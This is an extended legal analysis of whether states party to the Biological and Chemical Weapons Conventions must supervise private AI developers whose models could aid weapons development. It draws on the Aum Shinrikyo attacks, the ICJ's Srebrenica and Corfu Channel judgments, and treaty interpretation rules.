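# State due diligence duties over private AI developers under the biological and chemical weapons treaties

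## The two treaties and how they reach private companies

Most of the world's states gave up biological and chemical weapons under the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 (BWC) and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 (CWC). Both treaties place duties on states, not companies, and neither mentions artificial intelligence (AI). But private companies make the most capable general-purpose AI models, some of which can help a person with the science behind such weapons. Whether a state party (a state that has joined the treaty) must regulate its AI developers depends on a few short provisions about what each state must do at home, and on general rules of international law about dangers created by private actors.

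### What the treaties ban

The BWC opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and entered into force on 26 March 1975. Its main articles appear in *Biological Weapons Convention*, a collection of texts from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). Under Article I, each state party undertakes never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain biological agents or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes, or weapons and equipment designed to use them for hostile purposes. Article III also bans transferring any of these to anyone, and helping other states or international organisations to obtain them.

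The CWC entered into force in 1997. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) administers it and publishes the official text, *Chemical Weapons Convention*. Article I bans developing, producing, acquiring, stockpiling, retaining, transferring and using chemical weapons. It also bans military preparations to use them, and helping "anyone", "in any way", with activities the treaty forbids to a state party. States must declare relevant chemicals and plants, and OPCW inspectors check them. The BWC has no inspectorate. Talks on a monitoring regime failed in 2001, and the parties rely on a small support unit in Geneva that they set up in 2006.

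Both definitions depend on purpose. A vaccine laboratory may keep a dangerous pathogen in quantities that suit its research, but a new toxin with no peaceful use is banned as soon as someone makes it, whether or not it is on any list. The CWC's lists, called schedules, specify which chemicals states must declare and open to inspection, and do not limit the ban. The method of production does not matter under either treaty, so a toxin that someone designs with an AI model for an attack has the same legal status as one from a 1960s weapons laboratory.

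### Two ways a state can answer for a company

Article I of both treaties binds "Each State Party", and a company cannot be a party. Some other rules of international law do apply directly to private persons. According to the ICRC's *1972 Convention on the Prohibition of Biological Weapons*, a 2021 fact sheet, the ban on using biological weapons in armed conflict is customary law that also binds non-state actors. The International Criminal Court can also try individuals for using these weapons in war, where states have accepted a 2017 amendment to its statute. Neither rule applies to a company that trains a model in peacetime.

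The International Law Commission, the UN body of legal experts that codifies international law, drew up the general framework for holding states responsible in its 2001 Articles on State Responsibility. A state commits a wrongful act when conduct attributable to it, including a failure to act, breaches one of its international obligations. A state can therefore answer for a company only if the law attributes the company's act to the state or the state failed in its own duty to control the company.

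Suppose a company sells access to a model, and a customer uses it to produce a toxin for an attack. If the company had worked with the customer on the government's behalf, the law would treat the state as having developed a biological weapon, in breach of Article I. This is rare, because a state is not normally responsible for private conduct. The main exceptions are for companies that exercise public powers or act under the state's direction. If no exception applies, the state's responsibility depends on what its legislature, regulator and police did beforehand. The state's breach is then its own failure to act, and the company may have broken no law, perhaps because no relevant law existed.

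If a ministry knowingly helped the customer, however, that help would be the state's own act because officials are part of the state, and there would be no need to consider the company's conduct. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable models, mostly act for their own commercial reasons, so the treaties reach them mainly through the provisions on national measures.

### The provisions on national measures

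The BWC has one such provision and the CWC has two, the longer of them in three parts.

| Provision | What the state must do | About what | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| BWC Article IV | "take any necessary measures to prohibit and prevent" | Development, production, stockpiling, acquisition or retention of what Article I bans | "within the territory of such State, under its jurisdiction or under its control anywhere" |
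| CWC Article VII(1)(a) | "Prohibit natural and legal persons", "including enacting penal legislation" | "any activity prohibited to a State Party" | "anywhere on its territory or in any other place under its jurisdiction" |
| CWC Article VII(1)(b) | "Not permit" | The same activities | "in any place under its control" |
| CWC Article VII(1)(c) | Extend its penal law | The same activities | "anywhere", if done by "natural persons, possessing its nationality" |
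| CWC Article VI(2) | "adopt the necessary measures to ensure" | That people develop, make, hold, transfer or use toxic chemicals only for permitted purposes | "within its territory or in any other place under its jurisdiction or control" |

BWC Article IV requires states both to prohibit certain acts, which means making them unlawful, and to prevent them, which means stopping them from happening. A state that passes a criminal law but never enforces it has met only the first of these duties. Article VII(1) of the CWC does not contain the word "prevent", but that is a weak basis for a government that might argue a good penal code is enough for chemical weapons. The article opens with a general duty to adopt "the necessary measures" to implement the treaty, and the words "In particular" introduce its three lettered duties, so those duties are only part of the general one. Article VI(2) also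 uses "ensure", which is on its face a stronger verb than "prohibit" or "prevent", and its first sentence covers all toxic chemicals and their precursors, including those outside the schedules.

Only Article VII(1)(a) of the CWC mentions companies, through the term "legal persons". It also requires each state party to forbid its companies to assist anyone with chemical weapons, because the CWC forbids the state itself to do so. BWC Article IV covers development or production by anyone but omits transfer and assistance, a gap that the parties have since tried to close through agreed understandings.

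Beyond a state's territory, the treaties refer to its jurisdiction, which is legal authority, for example over a ship that flies its flag, and its control, which is power in fact, for example over land that its army occupies. The CWC's duties, apart from the one about nationals, apply to places. The BWC's phrase "under its control anywhere" is looser, and a lawyer could read it to cover an activity that the state controls from a distance. This may matter for a developer with its headquarters in one country, its data centres in another and its customers in many more. The CWC's rule on nationals abroad would be of limited help there, because it covers only natural persons, such as an engineer who works overseas, and not the company that employs her.

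VERTIC, a London organisation that helps governments draft implementing laws, lists what a state should enact in *National Implementation Measures*. The list includes criminal offences, enforcement powers and controls on "dual-use chemical equipment, software and technology". The CWC's articles on national measures do not mention software, so its inclusion is advice about what the treaty's general wording requires in practice. Still, it shows that the idea of regulating software to implement the CWC is not unique to AI.

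### Rules for interpreting the treaties

Words like "necessary", "prevent" and "ensure" can be read in different ways, and the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sets out rules for interpreting them. Under Article 31, an interpreter reads the terms in good faith, in their ordinary meaning, in their context (which includes the preamble and the rest of the treaty) and in the light of the treaty's object and purpose. The interpreter must also take account of later agreements between the parties about the meaning, later practice that establishes such an agreement, and other rules of international law that apply between them. Article 32 allows the interpreter to use the negotiating records and the circumstances of the treaty's conclusion to confirm the result, or to determine the meaning where Article 31 leaves it obscure or leads to an absurdity. The Vienna Convention does not apply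 to treaties concluded before it entered into force in 1980, and the United States, home to several of the largest AI developers, has never ratified it. However, the International Court of Justice (ICJ) treats Articles 31 and 32 as customary law, which binds states even where the Convention does not apply.

The parties to the BWC have used later agreements, declared at Review Conferences, to settle what its text left open. Article I omits the word "use", but the ICRC recounts that these conferences, held about every five years to examine the treaty, have regularly declared that use would violate it, since nobody can use a weapon without possessing it. In their 2006 declaration, which the ICRC also reproduces, the parties reaffirmed that Article I covers every new advance in biology and "in other fields of science relevant to the Convention". That phrase is wide enough to include computer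 science. The parties are interpreting the treaty when they "reaffirm" what an article covers, but only recommending a policy when they "encourage" codes of conduct, as they did in the same document. A state that ignores such a recommendation does not break the treaty by doing so.

These rules favour a demanding reading of Article IV. "Prevent" must add something to "prohibit", since it would otherwise be redundant. In the preamble, the states parties say they are determined "to exclude completely the possibility" of biological agents being used as weapons, and convinced that no effort should be spared to minimise the risk. But other provisions support a less demanding reading. Both treaties leave each state to act in accordance with its constitutional processes, so it can largely choose between a statute, a licensing scheme and agency rules. Article VI(11) of the CWC also requires states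 to carry out Article VI in a way that avoids hampering economic and technological development. A government could cite that provision against a sweeping restriction on AI in chemistry, but could hardly use it to justify doing nothing.

### Conduct, result and due diligence

How much a state must do depends on whether its duty is an obligation of result or an obligation of conduct. An obligation of result requires the state to bring about a stated outcome, and the state breaches it if the outcome is missing, however hard it tried. An obligation of conduct requires a proper effort, so a state can meet it even if the harm occurs. The standard for that effort is due diligence, the degree of care that international law expects of a state in preventing harm or wrongdoing by others.

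A public swimming pool illustrates all of these. A rule that a lifeguard must be in the chair during opening hours is an obligation of result, so an empty chair is a breach even if nobody gets into trouble. The lifeguard's duty to keep swimmers from drowning is an obligation of conduct, because someone may drown despite everything a good lifeguard could do. Due diligence is how closely the lifeguard has to watch, and a wave pool full of children requires closer watching than two adults swimming lengths.

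The duty to enact penal legislation under CWC Article VII(1)(a) is a duty of result, so a state without such a law is in breach even if nobody has made a weapon. "Prevent" in BWC Article IV is more naturally read as a duty of conduct, since no government can guarantee that nobody will ever secretly grow a pathogen. "Ensure" is harder to classify. In ordinary English it means guaranteeing an outcome, but an international tribunal has read the same verb in the law of the sea as a duty of conduct. Neither weapons treaty contains the words "due diligence", so the required level of care has to come from general international law and from cases about other subjects.

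### Why AI models matter to the treaties

The level of care also depends on what a state knows about the danger, and since March 2026 the parties to the CWC have had an official account of it. The OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) sets out the findings of a working group of 15 experts from 14 states parties, which the organisation's Director-General had set up. The group found that AI tools already speed up the planning of chemical synthesis and the prediction of toxicity, and that people could misuse the same tools to design or modify toxic chemicals with less expertise and in less time. Automated laboratories could reduce the importance of a chemist's hands-on skill and of some traditional signs of a weapons programme. The group recommended that the OPCW keep a list of companies offering AI synthesis tools, with special attention to tools open to the public without any check on the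 user, and that it draw up indicators to help national authorities recognise misuse. It made 16 recommendations in all, none of them for states to legislate for AI developers. The report is expert advice rather than an agreement between the parties, so it does not change what the CWC means, but it makes it difficult for a government to argue that it could not have foreseen the risk.

In biology, the concern extends to two kinds of model. General-purpose models can explain laboratory work and help users find out why an experiment failed. Biological design tools, trained on genetic or protein data, propose new biological sequences; in 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute in California used one to design working viruses that infect bacteria. Khotcholava (2026), in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum*, written for the UN's disarmament research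 institute, argues that measures to strengthen the BWC must cover AI-enabled risks. OpenAI has also recognised such risks in rating its own models. When it launched its ChatGPT agent in 2025, it treated the agent as "High capability" in biology and chemistry and switched on extra safeguards, although it had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. In its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI called GPT-6 Astra, released that September, the most capable model it had ever broadly deployed. The technology site Notebookcheck reported that this model also has a High rating for biological and chemical risk, one level below the top. OpenAI assigned these ratings under its own rules, and a precautionary rating does not prove that a model has helped anyone make a weapon.

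Such a rating also does not make the model a weapon. BWC Article I bans equipment only if it is designed to use biological agents for hostile purposes, and the CWC's definition covers toxic chemicals, munitions and equipment specifically designed for employing those munitions. A general-purpose model fits none of these descriptions. The duty to prevent does not depend on whether the model is a weapon, because it concerns what people do with the model. BWC Article IV requires measures against the development of biological weapons by anyone in the state's territory, whatever tools they use. If a company's product is a foreseeable means of developing such weapons, the "necessary measures" may include rules for the company.

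The treaties require states to take only "necessary" measures, which limits how far this duty extends. Libraries, search engines and glassware can also help a poisoner, but nobody supposes that the treaties oblige states to license them all. A rule for AI developers is necessary only if their models add materially to what a would-be attacker could do without them, and if the rule would reduce that danger. Both conditions depend on evidence, and a government cannot assess them without finding out what the models can do.

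## Aum Shinrikyo: what the duty to prohibit and prevent requires

Japan joined the BWC in June 1982 and passed a statute to implement it the same year. About a decade later, the Japanese religious group Aum Shinrikyo was trying to produce biological weapons, and it went on to make a nerve agent and kill people with it. The case shows how much a state can miss even with a ban in law, so it is a useful test of the phrase "any necessary measures to prohibit and prevent" in Article IV.

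### The attacks and the treaties in force

Aum Shinrikyo had about 50,000 members, including roughly 10,000 in Japan and 30,000 in Russia, and more than $1 billion in assets, according to *Chemical/Biological Terrorism* (1996), an article in *Politics and the Life Sciences*. Zanders (2016), in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*, counts three deliberate releases of sarin, a nerve agent, within about a year. In March 1994 members tried to kill the leader of a rival religious movement, but their equipment failed and contaminated them instead. On 27 June 1994 they released sarin in the town of Matsumoto, killing seven people. On 20 March 1995 they released it in the Tokyo underground, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,500. Lawfare puts the number of injured at 6,252.

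The group had also worked on biological agents, including anthrax bacteria and botulinum toxin, for several years before the Tokyo attack. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012) reconstructs that work, partly from interviews with former insiders. The biological programme caused no known deaths, and NTI's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* calls it a failure.

The BWC does not cover sarin, which is a synthetic chemical and not a toxin. The CWC does, but at the time of the attacks it was not yet in force and Japan had not ratified it. Japan's duty under Article IV of the BWC therefore concerned Aum's biological programme, which hurt nobody. Japan could still have breached that duty, because Article IV requires states to prevent the development, production and acquisition of biological weapons. A group that obtains a pathogen to attack people has already done one of those things, even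 if the attack fails. No court has decided whether Japan breached Article IV, so the case is not a legal precedent, though it is evidence of what prevention takes in practice.

### What Japanese law prohibited

Japan's implementing statute, Law No. 61 of 1982, allows people to hold biological agents and toxins only for peaceful purposes and punishes anyone who produces, possesses, transfers, receives or uses biological weapons. The Government of Japan's *Report on the implementation of Security Council resolution 1540 (2004)* (2006) confirms that the statute applies to non-state actors. It adds that ministers may order people who "professionally handle" biological agents to report on their activities and that failing to report is an offence.

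That account describes the statute as amended by 2006, so some of these powers may be newer than Aum's programme. The cabinet order naming the responsible ministries dates only from 1995, according to a table of measures submitted by the Permanent Mission of Japan to the United Nations (2026), though an earlier order may have existed. Even if ministers could already demand reports in 1993, that power was better suited to overseeing a drug company than a religious group that hid its laboratory.

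Japan had no equivalent statute for chemical weapons. Before April 1995 no Japanese law specifically banned making sarin, so police who suspected it had to rely on general offences such as preparing to commit murder, which required evidence of a plan to kill.

### Why the authorities did not step in

Officials had several warnings. In the summer of 1993 residents of Kameido, a district of Tokyo, complained of a foul smell from an Aum building. Members refused to let local officials inside. The officials saw no obvious danger to health and checked only from outside. Aum had been releasing anthrax bacteria from the roof. After the Matsumoto attack a year later, police spent months investigating an innocent local resident. By the end of 1994 they had found chemical traces of sarin in soil near Aum's main compound, and a national newspaper reported the finding on 1 January 1995. Police raided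 the compound on 22 March, two days after the Tokyo attack.

Aum's legal status helps explain the authorities' inaction. The group had registered as a religious corporation in 1989, and Japanese officials were wary of interfering with religion, which the state had persecuted before 1945. Hirata (2001), a member of an association of about 300 lawyers opposing Aum, argued that religious status should no longer be a reason for inaction and called for "full use of existing laws". Hirata wrote as an opponent of the group, but the complaint fits what happened at Kameido. Japan's prefectural police forces also worked separately, and none of them had all the information about the group. Lawfare, relaying a newspaper column on the study by Danzig and colleagues, wrote that the case shows "how lax police can be".

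The courts eventually enforced the criminal law. Aum's leader, Shoko Asahara, received a death sentence in February 2004 after decisions in 13 cases, according to a Japanese attorney's summary in the newsletter of a cult-research association (ICSA, 2009). That was almost nine years after the Tokyo attack. Prosecution on this timescale may deter later groups, but it could not have stopped Aum. At Kameido, officials already had a ban on biological weapons, but they lacked a reason to suspect that anyone was breaking it, the expertise to recognise the signs, and a clear power to enter and inspect.

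### What Japan enacted afterwards

Japan closed the gap in its chemical law within weeks. According to *Chemical Weapons*, a page from Japan's economy ministry (METI), the country enacted its Chemical Weapons Prohibition Law on 5 April 1995, 16 days after the Tokyo attack. Controls on sarin and similar chemicals took effect on 5 May, two years before the CWC entered into force. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs writes that the attack spurred Japan's early ratification of the CWC that September.

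The new law combined a ban with supervision. Article 3 of the Government of Japan's *Act on Prohibition of Chemical Weapons and Control of Specific Chemicals* (1995) forbids "any person" to manufacture chemical weapons. The act also requires companies to get permission before they make or use the chemicals on the CWC's schedules, to keep records and to accept inspections. In December 1995 Japan also amended its law on religious corporations to require them to file financial documents and to allow the authorities to question them.

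Japan took much longer to regulate biological agents. Under an action plan of December 2004, ministries were to ask facilities, as an interim measure, for regular reports on the dangerous pathogens they held. The plan also called for a bill in 2006 that would make such reports compulsory, regulate transfers and allow on-site inspection. Around that time, more than ten years after the Tokyo attack, the government was still finding out which companies held dangerous agents. Japan told the Sixth BWC Review Conference about an inquiry that asked some 600 domestic companies whether they held any of 83 agents and toxins that terrorists might use.

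In *National preparedness against biological threats* (2010), a paper for a BWC meeting, the Government of Japan described the country as one "where acts of bioterrorism have been plotted" and said it was taking the necessary domestic measures in response. These later steps show that Japan came to consider its existing criminal statute insufficient. They do not prove that Article IV had required them all along, since a government may do more than a treaty demands.

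### Who decides what is "necessary"

Each state makes the first decision about which measures to take. The UN's disarmament office writes in its guide to implementing the BWC (UNODA 2023) that there is "no agreed checklist" of necessary measures and that the right set depends on a country's size, industry, legal system and other circumstances. The guide has no legal force, and UNODA expressly says it adds no obligations, but few lawyers would dispute this point.

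Another state party, or a court with jurisdiction, may ask whether a government's measures were adequate for the risks it faced, because Article IV refers only to "necessary" measures. States that want to keep the final judgement for themselves usually say so in the treaty. The main world trade agreement, for example, allows a government to take action "which it considers necessary" for its security. In a 1986 judgment between Nicaragua and the United States, the ICJ contrasted that phrase with a treaty containing only the word "necessary", and held that it could review the government's opinion under the plainer wording.

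UNODA also advises each state to base its measures on "its own assessment of the biological risks it faces". A government that has never made such an assessment cannot easily argue that it judged further measures unnecessary.

According to UNODA, every state party to the BWC has to adopt some measures, even where treaties automatically become part of national law, because the BWC contains no penalties of its own and gives no authority the job of enforcing it. UNODA therefore rejects reading "any necessary measures" as "such measures as may be necessary, if there are any", which might let a state conclude that it need do nothing. The more sensible interpretation of "necessary" is that the state must have some combination of measures capable of preventing the banned activity, and may choose which. Otherwise, if a licensing scheme and an inspection scheme would each work, a government could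 argue that neither is strictly necessary, since the other would do, and so avoid both.

### "In accordance with its constitutional processes"

This phrase lets each state decide which body acts and by what procedure. A federal state may leave part of the work to its provinces, and a parliament may delegate details to a ministry. It is less clear whether a state can also use its constitution to justify having no measure at all. Japan might have cited its guarantee of religious freedom, and the United States might cite its protection of speech if a court treated publishing an AI model as speech.

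The word "processes" suggests procedure more than substance. Under Article 27 of the Vienna Convention, a state may not rely on its internal law to justify a failure to perform a treaty. The CWC's rules on challenge inspections expressly let a state take account of its constitutional obligations on property and searches, so its drafters knew how to write a substantive exception when they wanted one. BWC Article IV has no such wording. If a constitution rules out one measure, the state should look for another that achieves the same end. At Kameido, for instance, a judge's warrant could have protected religious freedom and still let officials into the building.

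### Whether Article I limits the measures

Article IV prohibits anyone from developing or acquiring the "agents, toxins, weapons, equipment and means of delivery specified in Article I", but it does not specify what a government's measures must regulate. This wording weighs against an argument that a government could make, that its measures need only deal with the listed objects and that an AI model is not one of them. Governments already act on this understanding when they vet laboratory staff or review research proposals, neither of which are listed objects.

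A measure counts under Article IV only if it helps keep people from obtaining the items in Article I. The BWC therefore does not support regulating AI models because of fraud, cyberattacks or lost jobs, however serious those are.

Merriam (2014) points out in *The International Legal Regime Affecting Bioterrorism Prevention* that Article IV, like Article I, does not mention use, but accepts that the omission matters little in practice.

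### What the Review Conferences agreed

At the first Review Conference after the Tokyo attack, in late 1996, the parties addressed terrorism directly. *The Biological Weapons Convention in the Age of Synthetic Nucleic Acids*, by Alexanian, Berman and colleagues, traces what the parties have agreed about Article IV since then, using a 2022 compilation by the BWC's support unit.

| Review Conference | Outcome on national measures |
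|---|---|
| Fourth (1996) | National measures should "exclude use of biological and toxin weapons in terrorist or criminal activity" |
| Fifth (2001–2002) | No final declaration |
| Sixth (2006) | States should adopt "legislative, administrative, judicial and other measures, including penal legislation"; each should name a national contact point |
| Seventh (2011) and Eighth (2016) | The same range of measures, with the aim of preventing anyone from carrying out banned activities |
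| Ninth (2022) | No new declaration on each article, but a new working group on strengthening the treaty |

Since 1996, a state party has had little room to argue that Article IV concerns only government weapons programmes. The 2006 wording also lists penal legislation as one of several measures, which suggests that the parties did not think a criminal statute was enough.

The legal force of these declarations is less certain. The parties adopted them by consensus, so an interpreter can treat them as later agreements about the treaty's meaning. But according to UNODA, the conferences "called upon" states to adopt the measures, which is closer to a recommendation than to an interpretation. The declarations are good evidence that "necessary measures" can include administrative supervision, but weaker evidence that a state without it is in breach.

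The Ninth Review Conference left this question open. Its president, Leonardo Bencini, said that "no issue would be off the table" in the new working group, including verification and legally binding measures (quoted in Dando and Whitby 2024). Creating a group to discuss new obligations does not itself change what Article IV means.

### Resolution 1540

The Security Council went further in April 2004 with Resolution 1540, adopted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which allows it to bind all member states. Paragraph 2 requires all states to adopt and enforce "appropriate effective laws" that prohibit any non-state actor from making, acquiring, possessing, developing, transporting, transferring or using nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Those laws must also prohibit attempting, assisting or financing any of these activities, or taking part in them as an accomplice.

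Paragraph 3, on prevention, requires states to "take and enforce effective measures to establish domestic controls" against the spread of these weapons, including controls over related materials. It specifies accounting and security for such items, physical protection, border controls, and export controls with penalties for violators.

The resolution goes further than the BWC. It binds states outside the treaty, of which UNODA counted 12 in April 2023. It names non-state actors, whom the BWC covers only by implication, and defines them widely enough to include companies. It requires states to adopt "effective" laws and enforce them, so a statute that nobody applies does not satisfy it. Paragraph 2 also requires these laws to cover use, transfer and assistance, which are all missing from BWC Article IV.

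The resolution applies less directly to AI. The Council defined "related materials" as materials, equipment and technology that could be used to design or make the weapons and that are covered by relevant treaties, arrangements or national control lists. An AI model could count as such technology, but the controls in paragraph 3 would clearly apply to it only once one of these covered it. According to Alexanian and colleagues, later resolutions called on states to take account of "rapid advances in science and technology", which encourages states to update their lists but does not require them to add any particular item. The word "including" before the reference to related materials suggests that the duty to establish controls extends beyond the lists, although a government could fairly answer that the Council gave no example of a control on general-purpose software.

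### The narrow and the broad reading

On a narrow reading of Article IV, a state need only make biological weapons a crime and prosecute offenders. The treaty's history gives this reading some support. Merriam considers it likely that the negotiating states did not think bioterrorism possible. Arai, in *化学・生物兵器の軍縮・不拡散体制へのインプリケーション*, a Japanese study of chemical and biological disarmament, writes that preventing terrorism by non-state actors was not the direct aim of either weapons treaty. State practice also seems to favour it. Merriam, relying on research from 2008, reports that only a small number of parties had passed laws or taken administrative measures under Article IV.

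This evidence is weaker than it looks. Few of the parties had even a criminal statute, so their practice does not favor the narrow reading over the broad one. It also does not show that they agreed on what the duty means, since they kept calling for more measures at their conferences. The negotiators' intentions matter less than the wording they chose, which covers development or production by anyone in a state's territory.

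The threat of punishment deters crime only when there is a real chance of detection. This weakens a better argument for the narrow reading, which is that a state that punishes has, in a sense, also prevented, because fear of punishment deters people. Aum's leaders worked for years in a country where producing biological weapons was already a crime, and officials who visited in 1993 did not go inside.

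On the broad reading, a state must also supervise private activity that carries a serious risk of contributing to biological weapons. Alexanian and colleagues apply this reading to synthetic DNA and argue that states should require suppliers to screen orders and customers. Current state practice offers some support for the broad reading. *Preventing Biological Weapons Proliferation* (Smith, Brockmann and Bromley, 2026), written for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, describes laboratory oversight as a common way for states to implement their bans.

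The broad reading fits the text better because it gives "prevent" a meaning of its own. It also fits the Review Conference declarations and Resolution 1540. Its weakness is that nearly any activity in the life sciences carries some risk, and Article IV does not specify how much risk requires supervision. BWC Article X also weighs against the broad reading, since it requires states to implement the treaty without hampering economic and technological development. The broad reading is therefore persuasive as a general duty to supervise serious and known risks, but it does not prove that a state must adopt any particular scheme. The narrow reading is right that each state may choose its means. How much effort the state must then make depends on the standard of due diligence, which the ICJ addressed in its Srebrenica judgment.

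### What each reading would ask of a state with AI companies

The narrow reading would require little change. The state would check that its criminal law covers developing a biological weapon with the help of an AI model, including attempts and complicity. It might extend the offence to a company that knowingly helps a customer do this. The government would not need to know which models could give such help, and a company that carelessly released a dangerous model, without knowing of any plot, would probably commit no offence.

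The broad reading would require the state to find out which models add materially to an attacker's abilities. A public body would need responsibility for this, the expertise to judge the evidence, and the power to obtain test results and reports of misuse from developers. It would also need a way to make a company fix a serious danger. Japan's power to order reports from people who handle pathogens is a modest example, and a state could give an existing agency a similar power over AI developers.

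AI companies are not trying to make weapons, so they are closer to the businesses that supplied Aum than to Aum itself. *Chemical/Biological Terrorism* records that police later found Aum had acquired more than 100 tons of chemical ingredients. A seller of ordinary chemicals had no legal duty to ask what a religious group wanted with them. Supervision of AI developers would likewise fall on lawful businesses with mostly harmless customers, which is a reason to limit it to models and uses that carry a serious biological risk.

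A state might prefer to rely on voluntary agreements, under which companies let government experts test their models before release. UNODA includes voluntary standards and codes of conduct among the measures states can use to supplement their laws, so such agreements can be part of how a state meets its obligations under Article IV. Whether they are enough depends on what the government can do if a company refuses. If it has no power to demand the information, it is in much the same position as the officials at Kameido.

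## The Srebrenica judgment: when a state has failed to prevent

In July 1995, near the end of the war in Bosnia, Bosnian Serb forces killed more than 7,000 Bosnian Muslims at Srebrenica, according to *World Court finds Serbia Responsible for Breaches of Genocide Convention* (Morgan-Foster and Savoie, 2007). Bosnia and Herzegovina had already sued Serbia, which then formed one state with Montenegro, under the 1948 Genocide Convention. The judgment in that case (International Court of Justice, 2007) is the leading judicial account of what a state must do when a treaty obliges it to prevent crimes by others.

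The ICJ applied a strict test of "effective control" and held that the killings were not Serbia's own acts. It also held, by eleven votes to four, that Serbia had not been complicit in them. But it found, by twelve votes to three, that Serbia had broken its duty to prevent the genocide. Serbia was therefore responsible for its own inaction, and a state would usually be responsible on the same basis if someone misused a private company's AI model.

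The parties to the Genocide Convention undertake in Article I "to prevent and to punish" genocide. The ICJ accepted that effective penalties are among the best ways to prevent crimes, but held that the duty to prevent is separate from the duty to punish. The dispute over BWC Article IV is very similar. On the narrow reading, a state has done enough if it criminalises biological weapons and prosecutes offenders. The judgment supports the broad reading, which requires more.

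### What the Court expected of Serbia

The duty to prevent genocide is an obligation of conduct. The International Court of Justice held that a state must use "all means reasonably available" and is responsible if it "manifestly failed" to take measures that were within its power and might have helped prevent the genocide. The word "manifestly" leaves governments some room for judgement, because a reasonable decision that turns out badly is not a manifest failure. The Court called due diligence critical to this duty and said its content depends on the facts of each case.

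The most variable of those facts is the state's capacity to influence the people likely to commit the crime. That capacity depends on distance, on political and other links, and on what international law allows the state to do. No other party to the Convention had as much influence over the Bosnian Serbs as Serbia, which had close political, military and financial links with their leaders and army. In 1993 the Court had also ordered Serbia to ensure that people subject to its "influence" committed no genocide. Influence is much easier to establish than control. A government normally has more influence over a company on its own territory than Serbia had over an army across the border, because it can inspect the company, license it and take it to court.

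Serbia's authorities claimed they were powerless. The Court did not believe them, and added that proving their efforts would have failed would not have been a defence. Such proof is hard to produce, and several states acting together might succeed where one would fail. The same reasoning applies to a government that declines to restrict a dangerous AI model because customers could go to a foreign competitor, since no government would act if they all argued this way.

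### What a government knew, or must have known

The evidence of what Serbia's leaders knew was enough to prove a failure to prevent genocide, but not complicity in it. An accomplice must know that genocide is about to happen or under way. The Bosnian Serbs decided to kill the men of Srebrenica only shortly before doing so, and Bosnia could not show that Serbia's leaders knew of the decision. The duty to prevent begins earlier, when a state learns of a serious risk of genocide "or should normally have learned" of it.

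There was good evidence that Serbia's leaders knew of the serious risk. On 14 July 1995 the European Union's negotiator, Carl Bildt, told President Slobodan Milošević of his serious concern and pressed him to get aid agencies into Srebrenica. An American general, Wesley Clark, later testified that Milošević had admitted warning the Bosnian Serb commander, Ratko Mladić, "not to do this". Milošević denied saying so. The Court concluded that the risk must have been clear, and that Serbia had not shown that it did anything to avert the massacre.

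Governments often deny knowing of unlawful acts, and an older case addresses how to prove that they knew. On 22 October 1946, two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, and people died. The International Court of Justice (1949) never established who had laid the mines. It held that a state's control of its territory does not alone prove that it knew of an unlawful act there or shift the burden of proof. But because that control also makes it hard for the victim to gather evidence, the Court allowed the victim to rely on inferences that leave no room for reasonable doubt.

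The inferences against Albania were strong. It watched the channel closely, and had fired towards British cruisers that May. The minelayers would have needed at least two hours and would at times have been within about 500 metres of the shore. When the Court's experts sent a blacked-out boat past a lookout post on a moonless night, observers saw and heard it. After the British swept the minefield, Albania protested about the sweeping but not about the mines, and held no inquiry. The Court found that Albania must have known about the mines. Albania had therefore broken the duty of every state "not to allow knowingly its territory to be used" for acts contrary to other states' rights. Its coastguards had almost two hours to warn the ships and did nothing.

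*Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace* (2026), from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, derives two conditions from the case: the state must know of the potential harm, and reasonable action must have a real possibility of preventing or reducing it.

The 1949 *Corfu Channel* judgment rested on what Albania actually knew, which the Court had to infer. The 2007 test also covers what a state should have learned, which matters if a government avoids testing AI models so as not to find anything. Such ignorance might help the government if only the 1949 test applied, but under the 2007 test it would have to explain why it did not look into a risk that developers had acknowledged in their own ratings. *Statement by Mario Oyarzábal on the First Report on Due Diligence* (2026), a speech to the International Law Commission by one of its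 members, links the "ought to have known" standard to the vigilance expected of good government and argues that technological capability raises the threshold of what a state should know.

According to UNIDIR, a UN group of governmental experts writing about cyberattacks in 2021 did not expect states to monitor all digital activity on their territory. That guidance is voluntary, but it seems a sensible limit on vigilance over AI too, since a government can assess reports about dangerous models without reading every user's conversations.

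### A breach without compensation

The International Court of Justice awarded Bosnia no compensation for Serbia's failure to prevent the genocide. Serbia had broken its duty even if the genocide would have happened anyway, but it would have owed compensation only if the Court could conclude, with sufficient certainty, that proper efforts would have averted the genocide. The Court could not conclude this, so it gave Bosnia only a formal declaration that Serbia had broken the Convention.

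Albania, by contrast, had to compensate the United Kingdom. The causal link was much easier to see in that case, because a captain who is warned of a minefield ahead will normally turn back.

The ICJ returned to the subject on 19 November 2026 in *The Gambia v. Myanmar*, its judgment on the persecution of the Rohingya minority. According to Becker and Trapp's *The Court Has Now Opened the Door* (2026), the Court had never before held a state directly responsible for committing genocide. The International Commission of Jurists reports in *Myanmar* (2026) that the Court also found breaches of the duties to prevent and to punish, and ordered reparations, including compensation. Because Myanmar had committed the genocide itself, the order does not help a claimant whose only complaint is that a state failed to stop somebody else. The 2007 ruling on causation is still the best guide for such a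 claimant.

### Whether a breach needs an event

In its 2007 judgment, the International Court of Justice held that a state's duty to act to prevent genocide begins when the state should know of the serious risk, but that the state breaches this duty only if someone commits genocide or one of the related acts in the Genocide Convention. Serbia would therefore not have breached its duty if the massacre had never happened, even if it had ignored the risk.

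The Court took the rule from Article 14(3) of the International Law Commission's *Draft Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts*, under which the breach of a duty to prevent a given event "occurs when the event occurs" and lasts as long as the event does. The rule gives a breach a clear starting date and protects states from claims over dangers that never materialized. It also means that other states can complain of a breach only once prevention has failed. *Separate opinion of Judge Ranjeva* (2007) describes an enduring duty of vigilance that applies to all parties, which is hard to reconcile with a duty that no state can breach until the event occurs.

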